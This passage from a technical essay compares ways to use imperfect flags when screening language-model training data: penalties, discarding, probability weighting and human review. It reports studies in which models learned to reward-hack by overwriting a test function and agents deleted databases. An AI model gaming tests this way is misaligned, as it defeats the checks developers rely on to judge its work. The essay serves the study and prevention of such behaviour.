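Discarding flagged examples can also leave habits related to the flaw in place. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment with context distillation, in which a model responds to prompts that contain extra instructions, then trains on those responses with the instructions removed. Cheating could rise even when every outcome in the training data had a correct label. The written reasoning that came with many of the responses may explain this result. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. A filter that checks only the final answer for cheating would leave that reasoning in the training data.

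Penalties work well when the flags are almost always right. Li and Shi used fixed rules to detect forbidden actions, so there was little room for misclassification. On TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a real computer system, their rules flagged destructive commands such as deleting a database. An agent trained only on task success took 3.71 harmful actions per attempt, while an agent trained with the penalty as well took 0.66. Success rates were similar, at 12% without the penalty and 10% with it, and both were low because the model was small. The penalized agent also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with 4 for the other agent, so it wasn't avoiding harm by doing nothing.

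Training with penalties alone can teach a model to do nothing. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every run, a result they call the inaction trap. A chat model could fall into a similar trap if training penalised deceptive statements and gave too little reward for useful ones, because it could avoid most of the penalty by never committing to a claim.

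### The price of a false alarm

The choice between keeping, discarding and penalising follows from the same kind of arithmetic as the discard cutoff. Let $g$ be the gain from pushing the model away from a flawed example and $c$ the cost of pushing it away from a clean one, both relative to discarding. If $p$ is the probability that an example is flawed, a negative label is worth, on average,

$$pg - (1-p)\,c,$$

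which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

As before, $v$ is the value of keeping a clean example and $h$ the harm of keeping a flawed one, so keeping beats discarding below $v/(v+h)$. A negative label beats discarding above $c/(g+c)$. A band of scores in which discarding is best exists if the first number is smaller than the second:

$$\frac{v}{v+h} < \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

Cross-multiplying gives $vg + vc < cv + ch$, and the term $vc$ cancels, which leaves

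$$vg < ch.$$

If the inequality runs the other way, discarding is never the best option. The developer should then go straight from keeping to penalising, at the point where the two are worth the same:

$$p = \frac{v+c}{v+h+g+c}.$$

In the invented dataset, $v$ is 1 and $h$ is 10, so the band disappears only if $g$ is more than ten times $c$. If $g$ is 1 and $c$ is 3, giving a clean example a negative label loses 4 points compared with keeping it, 1 for the lost example and 3 for the push. The developer should then keep examples with scores below 0.09, discard those between 0.09 and 0.75, and penalise only those above 0.75.

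| Score | Flawed | Clean | Value of negative labels relative to discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 − 3,600 = −2,800 |
| 0.76 | 760 | 240 | 760 − 720 = +40 |

Penalising everything above 0.3 lowers the total by 2,760 points, from 92,160 to 89,400. Penalising only the top group adds 40 points. That tiny gain depends on near-perfect calibration. If 74% of the top group were flawed instead of 76%, penalising it would lose 40 points. Removing the group is a much safer decision, because keeping it would lower the total by 7,360 points, and no plausible calibration error would make keeping it the better choice.

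The values of $g$ and $c$ are as arbitrary as the harm of 10, and the result is sensitive to them. If $c$ were 1, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and penalising the top group would add 520 points. $g$ probably also differs between stages of training. In a fixed set of demonstrations, discarding already removes most of the flawed material, so a penalty has little left to counteract. The case for penalties is stronger in reinforcement learning, because the model keeps producing new flawed rollouts and the missed ones keep earning rewards.

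### A direct comparison in reinforcement learning

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared penalties with discarding in an early version of the coding task that their team used again in 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 LeetCode programming problems of medium or high difficulty. A function called run_tests() checked each solution. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that a model could replace the function by defining its own version. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its responses. Without any intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, it cheated on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it gave a correct answer but still replaced the tests.

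The penalty was 3 points, equal to the reward for a correct solution. Discarding, which the benchmark calls screening, removed flagged rollouts from the training update. Each treatment ran with five sources of flags: true labels, labels randomly corrupted to 90% accuracy, labels randomly corrupted to 70% accuracy, a probe, and a judge. Each combination ran with three random seeds, for a total of 15 runs per treatment.

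With true labels, both treatments nearly eliminated cheating, with final rates of about 0% for penalties and 0.9% for discarding. Both also produced models that were better at programming than those trained on the same problems without the loophole. This surprised Wong, Engels and Nanda, who don't have a firm explanation for it.

With imperfect flags, most runs either stayed free of cheating or reached cheating rates of 40 to 60%. Cheating rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged rollouts and in one that penalized them. That one run used the 90% labels and raised the average cheating rate for its group of three to 15%. The probe was right about only 80% of rollouts during training, but no run with penalties based on it was cheating at the end, while one of the three runs that discarded the rollouts it flagged learned to cheat. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half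 the time during training but caught roughly 85 to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on it still protected against cheating, while two of the three discarding runs learned to cheat.

At the same classifier accuracy, discarding flagged examples led the model to solve 2.3 percentage points more coding problems than penalizing them did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). Under both treatments, models were worse at coding when the classifier was less accurate. Classifier accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with cheating.

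*Steering RL Training* offers several explanations for this pattern. Even with perfect labels, discarding removed only successful cheating. Unsuccessful attempts to replace the tests stayed in the data and became more common, which probably explains the slow rise to 0.9%. Penalties also suppressed these attempts. Coding suffered because the reward applies to a whole response and doesn't indicate which part earned the penalty. With enough examples, the model can learn that replacing the tests is the problem, but when many flags are wrong, the penalties probably discourage some ordinary code as well.

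Discarding also failed in a way specific to reinforcement learning. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of the rollouts, so each remaining rollout had more influence on the update. Correct solutions were rare, and most honest attempts earned little reward. A few cheats that the probe missed earned full reward and dominated the update, and cheating took over within a few steps.

The penalty failure came from a penalty that was too small. With 90% of cheating caught, an attempt to cheat earned

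$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

points on average, whereas an honest failure earned 0.5. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the average for cheating to −0.1. This agrees with the condition $rP > G$, which a penalty equal to the gain can't satisfy at any level of recall. The same penalty worked in other runs, and the likely reason is that failure wasn't the only alternative. In their later paper, Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points on average at this level of accuracy, including the problems the model solves and the false alarms it suffers. Cheating is a bad bet compared with that. It is still a good one on problems that the model has no hope of solving, so developers who train on very hard problems need larger penalties, which in turn make false alarms more costly.

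The comparison only weakly favors penalties. If both treatments were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance about a third of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a version of the study that adds the medical chat, also points to imperfect flags and variation between runs. The probe's success may not carry over either, because it was trained on examples of the same loophole it was used to detect. When Wong and colleagues used ten seeds, longer training and a probe that had not seen the loophole, most runs with penalties learned to cheat. They now recommend discarding flagged examples when the flags come from a probe.

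### Suppressing medical knowledge

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested negative labels during pretraining, combined with a filter like those that remove hazardous knowledge. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. A classifier ranked educational web documents by medical content. Glarou and Jaggi kept the least medical 80% of the text for ordinary training, discarded the next 15%, and used the most medical 5% as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on these examples. This three-part policy follows from the arithmetic, although they did not use that arithmetic to set the boundaries.

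To measure the effect, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the largest model, this took 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million tokens after filtering and suppression, about 20 times as many. The ratio was only 3 for the smallest model and grew with each increase in size. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, so suppression increases the amount of data needed for relearning but does not prevent it.

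The side effects were modest and fell mostly on biology, the subject closest to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly. In the largest model, suppression barely changed the loss on general text. Loss on the answers to biology exam questions was 0.59 higher than in an unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 higher after filtering alone. In the smallest model, the figures were 1.01 and 0.49.

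Some of the damage depends on the training method. Training software maintains running averages that determine the size and direction of each update. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used one shared set in a small model, the increase in loss on biology papers went from 0.57 to 25.6, and the model was no harder to retrain on medicine. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce $c$ by changing the training method, without a better classifier.

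In *DETER*, classifier errors affect both which documents are removed from ordinary training and which are used as negative examples. A missed medical document stays in ordinary training and is not used as a negative example, so suppression can counteract it only by generalising. Suppression did generalise to some extent, since the suppressed models became worse at medical exam questions and journal papers that were not among the negative examples. A false alarm removes a useful document, and if the document scores high enough, training also pushes the model away from its contents. Using only the highest-scoring 5% as negative examples should make this less common, since the classifier is presumably most reliable there. But Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so the experiment does not show how quickly suppression gets worse as errors increase.

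Their method may also work better for suppressing medical knowledge than for shaping a model's character, because deception can appear in a single sentence of an otherwise good response. Restricting suppression to medical tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, but it also made the medical knowledge easier to restore. A developer who trains against deceptive demonstrations faces a similar tradeoff, where the skills at risk include writing fiction and explaining how scams work. Testing those skills before and after training would show whether the negative labels had damaged them.

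## Weighting examples by the probability that they are sound

Many examples are too doubtful to use as negative labels but still too useful to discard. Probability weighting keeps them all and gives less weight to the more doubtful ones. Its results worsen gradually as the classifier makes more errors. But nearly every flawed example keeps some influence. In the invented dataset, the simplest weights do worse than a well-placed cutoff, and if a network trains for long enough, the weights can stop having any effect.

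### From a score to a weight

If $p$ is the probability that an example is flawed, the obvious weight is $1-p$, the probability that it is clean. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$. An example with a score of 0.40 has 60% of its normal influence. The weight is never negative, so a false alarm weakens what the model learns from a good example but doesn't push the model away from it.

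A developer who wants to be harsher on doubtful examples can raise the weight to a power, $(1-p)^k$. With $k=4$, a score of 0.40 gives a weight of 0.13 and a score of 0.05 gives 0.81. Reward-weighted regression, an older method from reinforcement learning, uses an exponential instead. It multiplies each example's loss by

$$e^{R/\beta},$$

where $R$ is a reward and $\beta$ controls how steeply the weights change. If the reward is $-p$, an example that is certainly clean has a weight of 1 and one that is certainly flawed has a weight of $e^{-1/\beta}$. That is 0.37 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 0.00005 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

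A hard cutoff is the extreme case, in which every weight is 0 or 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes dropping every attempt with a negative reward as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning in which those attempts have zero weight. Developers can also vary the size of penalties, and Wong and colleagues tried some that were proportional to the score.

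### Equal errors in both directions

Call the sum of the weights in a group its mass. If the scores are calibrated, a share $p$ of the examples with score $p$ are flawed, and each keeps a weight of $1-p$. The flawed mass kept is therefore $p(1-p)$ per example. The other $1-p$ of the examples are clean, and each loses $p$ of its weight, so the clean mass lost is also $p(1-p)$ per example. Over the whole dataset,

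$$\text{flawed mass kept} = \text{clean mass lost} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

| Score | Weight | Flawed mass kept | Clean mass lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 333 | 333 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 480 | 480 |
| 0.76 | 0.24 | 182 | 182 |
| Total | | 1,085 | 1,085 |

If each unit of clean mass adds 1 point and each unit of flawed mass subtracts 10, the weighted dataset scores about 86,070 points, while the cutoff at 1/11 scores 92,160. The weights keep 355 more units of clean mass than the cutoff does, but they also keep 645 more units of flawed mass.

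The expression $p(1-p)$ doesn't contain the harm $h$ or the value $v$, so a developer who uses the weight $1-p$ gets the same balance of errors whether a flawed example does slight or disastrous harm. Even if both kinds of error took away 1 point, the best cutoff, 0.5, would still outscore the weights, by 96,520 points to 95,830, because the total is linear in each weight.

Steeper weights come closer to the cutoff's total. Squaring the weight raises the total to about 88,800 points, and the fourth power raises it to about 90,310. The best power is between 5 and 6 and gives about 90,480. Higher powers reduce the weight of the 0.05 group too much, since 95% of that group is clean. Choosing a power is an indirect way of estimating how harmful a flawed example is, and a developer who can estimate that harm might as well put it into the formula for the cutoff.

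### When a partial weight is best

The case for weights is much stronger if each additional clean example adds less value than the one before. Suppose the 0.40 group contains all of the dataset's dialogue for fictional liars, and nothing else teaches the same skill. The first few hundred clean dialogues may teach most of it. Let the group's clean dialogues therefore be worth 250 times the square root of their mass, so that the first quarter of them supplies half of their total value. Each unit of flawed mass still subtracts 10 points.

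If every example in the group has weight $w$, the clean mass is $1{,}200w$, the flawed mass is $800w$, and the group is worth

$$V(w) = 250\sqrt{1{,}200\,w} - 8{,}000\,w.$$

The value is highest where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{250\sqrt{1{,}200}}{2\sqrt{w}} = 8{,}000, \qquad w = \frac{250^2 \times 1{,}200}{4 \times 8{,}000^2} \approx 0.29.$$

| Weight | Value of the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 2,344 |
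| 0.60 | 1,908 |
| 1 | 660 |

A weight of 0.29 beats both discarding the group and keeping it whole. The weight $1-p$, here 0.60, also beats both, but only because of the numbers in this example. If the skill were worth half as much, the best weight would be 0.07, and a weight of 0.60 would lose about 1,450 points compared with discarding the group. The right weight depends on $p$ and on how scarce and valuable the skill is, and a classifier for flaws does not measure scarcity.

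The result also depends on harm growing in proportion to the flawed mass. If harm also grew as a square root, both terms would be proportional to $\sqrt{w}$, and the best weight would again be 0 or 1. A partial weight helps when the benefits level off sooner than the harms. When a model can pick up a trait from a handful of examples, the harms may level off first.

In *Filter-then-Weight*, Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026) account for redundancy when choosing weights. Two examples with the same individual score may teach the same thing or different things, so their method compares the changes that examples would make to a model's parameters. It first picks a varied set of examples at full weight, choosing each to supply what the earlier picks have not. It then adjusts the weights so that the combined change is as close as possible to one that would help on a target task. When they replaced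 the first step with a simple ranking by score, the model reached a similar peak but got worse as training went on, because the ranking let in redundant examples. They also found that doing both steps at once was unstable on language models. The method measures usefulness but not flaws, so a developer would need to add a score for flaws to use it for screening.

### When the scores are wrong

Weights can also protect against errors in the scores. Suppose the classifier is overconfident about the three upper groups and reports 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60, when the true shares of flawed examples are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.76. The cutoff at 1/11 still gives the same decisions, because 0.10 is just above it. But a small change in the classifier that moved the middle score from 0.10 to 0.08 would put that group below the cutoff and reverse the decision about it.

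| Middle score | Flawed examples kept by the cutoff | Total with the cutoff | Flawed mass kept by the weights | Total with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 440 | 92,160 | 1,460 | 82,980 |
| 0.08 | 1,240 | 85,360 | 1,476 | 82,840 |

The cutoff suddenly admits 800 more flawed examples, while the weighted mass rises by only 16. The weights degrade more gracefully, but they start from a worse level. Even after the change, the cutoff keeps less flawed mass than the weights did before it. The weights do better only if the classifier gets much worse. If the score for the top group also fell to 0.08, the cutoff would keep the whole dataset and score 78,000 points, while the weights would score about 79,010.

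Wrong scores also break the equality between the two errors in a simple way. If an example's true probability is $p$ but its reported score is $s$, the flawed mass kept minus the clean mass lost is

$$p(1-s) - (1-p)s = p - s.$$

The overconfident classifier's scores add up to 960, but the dataset has 2,000 flawed examples. As a result, the total weight left on flawed examples (1,460) exceeds the total weight removed from clean ones (420) by 1,040. A developer can estimate this gap by labelling a random sample by hand and comparing the share of flawed examples with the average score.

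The sudden jump depends on 2,000 examples having exactly the same score. Real scores are usually more spread out, so a small shift in the classifier would move only a few examples across the cutoff. The danger is greater when similar examples get similar scores, such as when an update to a judge makes it a little more tolerant of one kind of flattery.

Combining the two methods, by discarding everything above 1/11 and weighting the rest by $1-p$, gives about 91,910 points with calibrated scores, only 250 fewer than the cutoff alone. But it doesn't remove the jump at the cutoff. If the middle group fell below the cutoff, it would enter with a weight of 0.92. To prevent that, the weights would have to start falling steeply well before the cutoff, which would also reduce the influence of many clean examples.

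### Weights that wear off

This arithmetic is correct only if an example with a weight of 0.24 has 24% of its normal influence on the finished model, which may not be true of a network that trains until it fits every example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, and multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the network labelled more images as the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the share of images it labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

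A large network can classify every training image correctly and then bring the loss on each one close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 0.24 makes little difference. Fitting some examples also doesn't require misfitting others, so there are no trade-offs for the weights to influence. In the simplest case, where a linear classifier can fully separate two classes, long training leads to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. That boundary depends on the examples' positions, not their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect for deep networks.

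Example weights continue to affect a model that can't fit all its training data. Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, showed this with two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression can only draw a straight line between them, so it had to misclassify some points, and the weights determined which. A small neural network separated the crescents perfectly whatever the weights were. When they repeated the cat and dog experiment, the networks trained with different example weights converged after about 230 epochs.

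When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the weights still had little influence, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. A large language model can also memorise flawed demonstrations. If it trained on the invented dataset until it fit every example, it might learn from all 2,000 flawed examples at close to full strength, whatever their weights. After a cutoff at 1/11, only 440 flawed examples would be left for it to learn from.

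Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the network continued to favour the other class. A developer who expects long training could therefore keep each example at random with probability $1-p$ and give full weight to those that stay. On average, this leaves the same total weight on flawed examples as weighting does, and the model can't memorise examples it never sees. Some of the weights' effect also survived under L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, but its strength then depended on the size of the penalty, which developers normally choose for other reasons.

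Language models seldom train for nearly 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but versions trained with very different example weights took more than 100 to give similar answers. A short fine-tuning run should therefore end while the weights still affect the model's answers.

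Weights have this temporary effect because they change how quickly a network learns different things. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps for the rare ones. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70.

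In a simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its weight multiplied by its prominence in the data. A bad habit that appears only in examples with a weight of 0.24 would therefore take about four times as long to learn as it would at full weight. Stopping training early would then help prevent the habit, but the AI model could still learn a habit that it would pick up very quickly at full weight.

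Fixed weights can change the outcome of ordinary fine-tuning. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to examples that a model already predicted well before fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the weights reduced its accuracy on a mathematics test by 0.8% but preserved 5.4% more of its accuracy on what it had learned in pretraining. The same weights would be a poor screen for character, because a pretrained model may predict flattery well.

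### Filtering, weighting and labelling in 2023

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of several ways to use a score. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a style guide. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of code.

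| Method | How it uses the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Discards documents with a poor average score | Least or second-least unwanted text, but the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Pushes the model away from poor sentences | Large improvement for toxicity, small for the other two |
| Reward weighting | Multiplies the loss by $e^{R/\beta}$ | Slight improvement, with a significant loss of general ability |
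| Conditional training | Labels each sentence as good or bad | Best balance overall |

A second version of reward weighting, which compared each reward with the model's prediction of it, did about as badly. Korbak and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$, so one unlucky choice doesn't explain the result. The weights probably didn't lose their effect during training either, since such a small model can't come close to memorising 3.3 billion tokens.

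Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of every sentence, and the model learns to predict text that fits the marker. When the model is used, the developer supplies the "good" marker. This lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The main advantage over filtering is that the model still learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from text marked as bad. Wrongly marking good text as bad therefore does less harm than wrongly removing it, so a developer can use a lower cutoff. Bad text wrongly marked as good still does its full harm, because the model learns to treat it as good. Conditional training doesn't guarantee safety either, since models trained with each of these methods produced more and more unwanted text over ten rounds of increasingly effective adversarial prompts.

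Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar ranking when post-training an 8-billion-parameter model. A reward model scored about 100,000 responses for helpfulness, and people then ranked the trained models' answers to 160 prompts. Conditional training ranked highest, roughly level with standard reinforcement learning, followed by filtering, the starting model, and reward weighting. When GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10, both filtering (6.05) and reward weighting (5.62) scored below the starting model (6.45).

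The weights in that experiment were very mild, which may explain much of the result. Hu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set $\beta$ to 5. Most responses had rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, so their weights ran from about 0.61 to 1.65. The data included rejected responses from preference pairs, and with these weights even poor responses kept more than half their normal influence. A developer can catch this problem before training by calculating the weight a clearly flawed example would receive.

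### Newer comparisons

Later experiments are less discouraging for weights, although none of them weights examples by the probability of bad character. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) come closest to a direct test. They used language models to write extra training examples for small text classifiers, scored each example by its distance from real examples of its class, and kept the best. One version gave full weight to every example that passed the filter, and another weighted each by the square of its rescaled score.

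The weighted version scored 0.22 points higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The difference was just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.053$, where $p$ is the chance of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good). The filter mattered far more, with a gain of 1.75 points over using no extra examples. The advantage of weighting was about 0.45 points with 10 real examples per class and disappeared with 50. This is consistent with diminishing returns, because a doubtful example helps most when there are few good ones.

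In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same software to test several selection methods and one weighting method on language models. They fine-tuned two models on up to 100,000 instructions and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples at equal weight | 39.4% | 31.9% |
| LESS, the best selection method | 45.2% | 45.0% |
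| Weighting | 42.9% | 45.3% |

On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, weighting and a different selection method scored almost the same on MMLU, at 72.2% and 72.1%, but selection scored higher on a mathematics test, at 64.4% to 59.6%. The weights depended on the model's loss on each example as training progressed. These results show that weighting can compete with selection when the aim is general ability, but they give little evidence of how it handles a small number of harmful examples.

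Research on harmful fine-tuning is more relevant to a model's character. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data want the model to stay safe even if some of the data are harmful. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) first used a hard filter, which discarded the examples that a guardrail model (a classifier for unsafe text) flagged. On a dataset made up entirely of harmful responses, one guardrail missed 3% and another missed 18%. Replacing the better guardrail with the worse one lowered the trained model's score on a safety test from 79% to 56%.

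The proposed alternative scores a response piece by piece. Each piece is weighted by the guardrail's probability that the response is safe up to that point, which is much like $1-p$. As the weight falls, a second term grows and pulls the model back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning. The model can therefore learn from the opening of a response that starts with a refusal and then gives harmful advice, while the rest has little effect. The method beat the best earlier defence by about 20% and remained effective with different guardrails. It's unclear how much of that gain came from the soft weights, because the method also judges smaller pieces of text and adds the pull towards the original model. That pull is useful because it counteracts what the model would learn from a flawed passage that still has some weight.

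*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) learns weights that make a dataset resemble a small set of safe examples and differ from a set of harmful ones, then makes a hard cut, keeping only the examples with the largest weights. The stated reason for the cut is that small contributions from severely harmful examples might add up. This concern is reasonable, because in the invented dataset the two upper groups supply 662 of the 1,085 units of flawed mass that the weights keep.

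The formula for weighting the remaining examples also suggests that most of the method's effect comes from the cut. The learned weights add up to 1 over the whole dataset, so in a large dataset each one is usually tiny. The method then replaces each weight $w$ with a number proportional to $e^w$, which is close to 1 when $w$ is tiny. Unless a few examples hold most of the total weight, the examples left after the cut all have nearly equal influence.

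A weight can also change during training if it comes from the model being trained. *Antibody* (2026) weights each example by how probable its response is under the model compared with a refusal. A safe model is more likely to refuse a harmful request than to comply, so harmful examples start with low weights. But the model still learns a little from them, which makes their responses more probable and raises their weights, so it learns from them faster. To slow this feedback, *Antibody* adds a step before fine-tuning that simulates it and trains the model to keep those weights low. Scores from a separate classifier avoid the feedback if they are fixed before training starts.

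## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

Giving a doubtful example less weight limits its influence but doesn't settle whether it is flawed. Tiered handling sends examples with middling scores to a person or a stronger model that can settle this. It works best when the doubtful examples are valuable and the reviewers are accurate. In the invented dataset, even perfect review barely beats a plain cutoff, and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time does worse than no review at all. Reviewers also never see flawed examples that the classifier passes with high confidence.

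### Chow's rule

The theory of when a classifier should decline to decide goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites his papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and $c$ for declining. If the more probable class has probability $q$, choosing it carries an average penalty of $1-q$, so the classifier should decline when $1-q$ is greater than $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, with two classes, the classifier declines when the probability of either class lies between $c$ and $1-c$, for example between 0.2 and 0.8 if $c$ is 0.2. If $c$ is above one half, the classifier should never decline, because guessing at random between the two classes has an average penalty of one half.

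The probabilities need to be accurate only near the edges of this band. With $c$ at 0.2, a classifier that gives 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88 still leads to the right decision. But an error that moves a score across an edge leads to the wrong one, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative that sets the two edges by minimising the total cost at the classifier's measured error rates, and cites studies in which this method did better on real data.

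### The review band

In screening, the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let $r$ be the cost of reviewing one example, in the same points as the value $v$ of a clean example and the harm $h$ of a flawed one. If the reviewer is always right, the developer keeps the example when it is clean and discards it when it is flawed, so review is worth, on average,

$$(1-p)\,v - r.$$

Keeping the example without review is worth $(1-p)v - ph$, so review is better when $ph > r$. Discarding it is worth 0, so review is better when $(1-p)v > r$. Review is therefore the best choice when

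$$\frac{r}{h} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{v}.$$

If $v$ and $h$ are both 1, this is Chow's band. The band disappears once $r$ reaches $vh/(v+h)$, which is about 0.91 in the invented dataset. The developer discards examples that score above the band, or gives them negative labels if their scores are high enough.

Suppose each review subtracts 0.55 points, a little more than half the value of a clean example. The band then runs from 0.055 to 0.45, and only the 0.40 group falls inside it.

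| Treatment of the 0.40 group | Clean examples kept | Flawed examples kept | Cost of review | Dataset total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92,160 |
| Perfect review | 1,200 | 0 | 1,100 | 92,260 |
| Review with 10% errors | 1,080 | 80 | 1,100 | 91,340 |

Perfect review recovers 1,200 clean examples, but the total rises by only 100 points because the deduction for 2,000 reviews offsets nearly all of those examples' value.

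Review helps most with examples near the cutoff between keeping and discarding, which is 1/11 here, rather than those with even odds of being flawed. A perfect review adds 0.36 points at a score of 1/11 and 0.05 at 0.40, but at 0.50 it loses 0.05 compared with discarding. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, uses language-model judges to score conversations and passes the most concerning ones to people. That makes sense for finding out how a finished model misbehaves, but in the invented dataset, reviewing the 0.76 group would subtract more points than its clean examples would add.

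### Reviewers who make mistakes

If a reviewer misjudges a share $e$ of both clean and flawed examples, review is worth

$$(1-p)(1-e)\,v - p\,e\,h - r.$$

With $e$ at 10%, the reviewer discards 120 of the clean examples in the 0.40 group and keeps 80 flawed ones. The 80 flawed examples subtract 800 points, and the total falls to 820 points below that from discarding the group without review. Reviewing this group beats discarding it only if the error rate is below about 1.1%. Even if reviewing itself subtracted no points, the error rate would have to be below 13%.

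The result changes if the doubtful examples are scarce. Suppose the 0.40 group is fictional dialogue and each clean example is worth 10 points. Keeping the whole group is then worth 4,000 points, and review is worth 8,900 even with 10% errors. Some doubtful examples may also be unusually valuable. *Training with Low-Label-Quality Data* argues that examples close to a classifier's decision boundary are hard to label but teach a model more than easy ones. Its method sends those examples for several reviews and prunes the ones whose labels look clearly wrong. This beat an existing pruning method on public data and on data from Meta. Those experiments measured how useful the examples were for training a classifier, so they offer only indirect support for reviewing examples of an assistant's behaviour.

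Developers can't usually measure a reviewer's error rate on character directly, because they have no answer key, but they can measure how often two reviewers agree. If both are right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Research assistants rated conversations with an AI model for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which uses this formula in a worked example where raters who are right 84% of the time agree about 73% of the time. By the same formula, reviewers with a 10% error rate would agree 82% of the time, and those with a 1.1% error rate would agree 98%.

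Reviewers agree about sycophancy well under 98% of the time. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people used a written rubric to label 48 interactions, and pairs of them agreed 86% of the time. For *FIGS* (2026), trained raters graded sycophancy in multi-turn conversations on a four-point scale. They gave the same grade only 53 to 55% of the time, although 92% of their grades were within one point of each other. A one-point disagreement matters little if the developer only wants to remove the worst conversations, but it can change whether a conversation is kept if the cutoff falls between the two grades.

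Studies of deception and cheating often score reviewers' agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three annotators who classified deception in 24 runs of a multi-agent game for *Four Bridges* (2026) scored 0.71, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. Their individual rates of agreement with the automatic classifier ranged from 75% to 96%. Two specialists who labelled 600 scenarios for *DECOR* (2026) scored above 0.80 in most subject areas but only 0.55 on responses about education. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), software engineers reviewed records of coding agents that averaged 26 utterances and scored 0.82, though they rejected more of the examples that involved subjective kinds of cheating.

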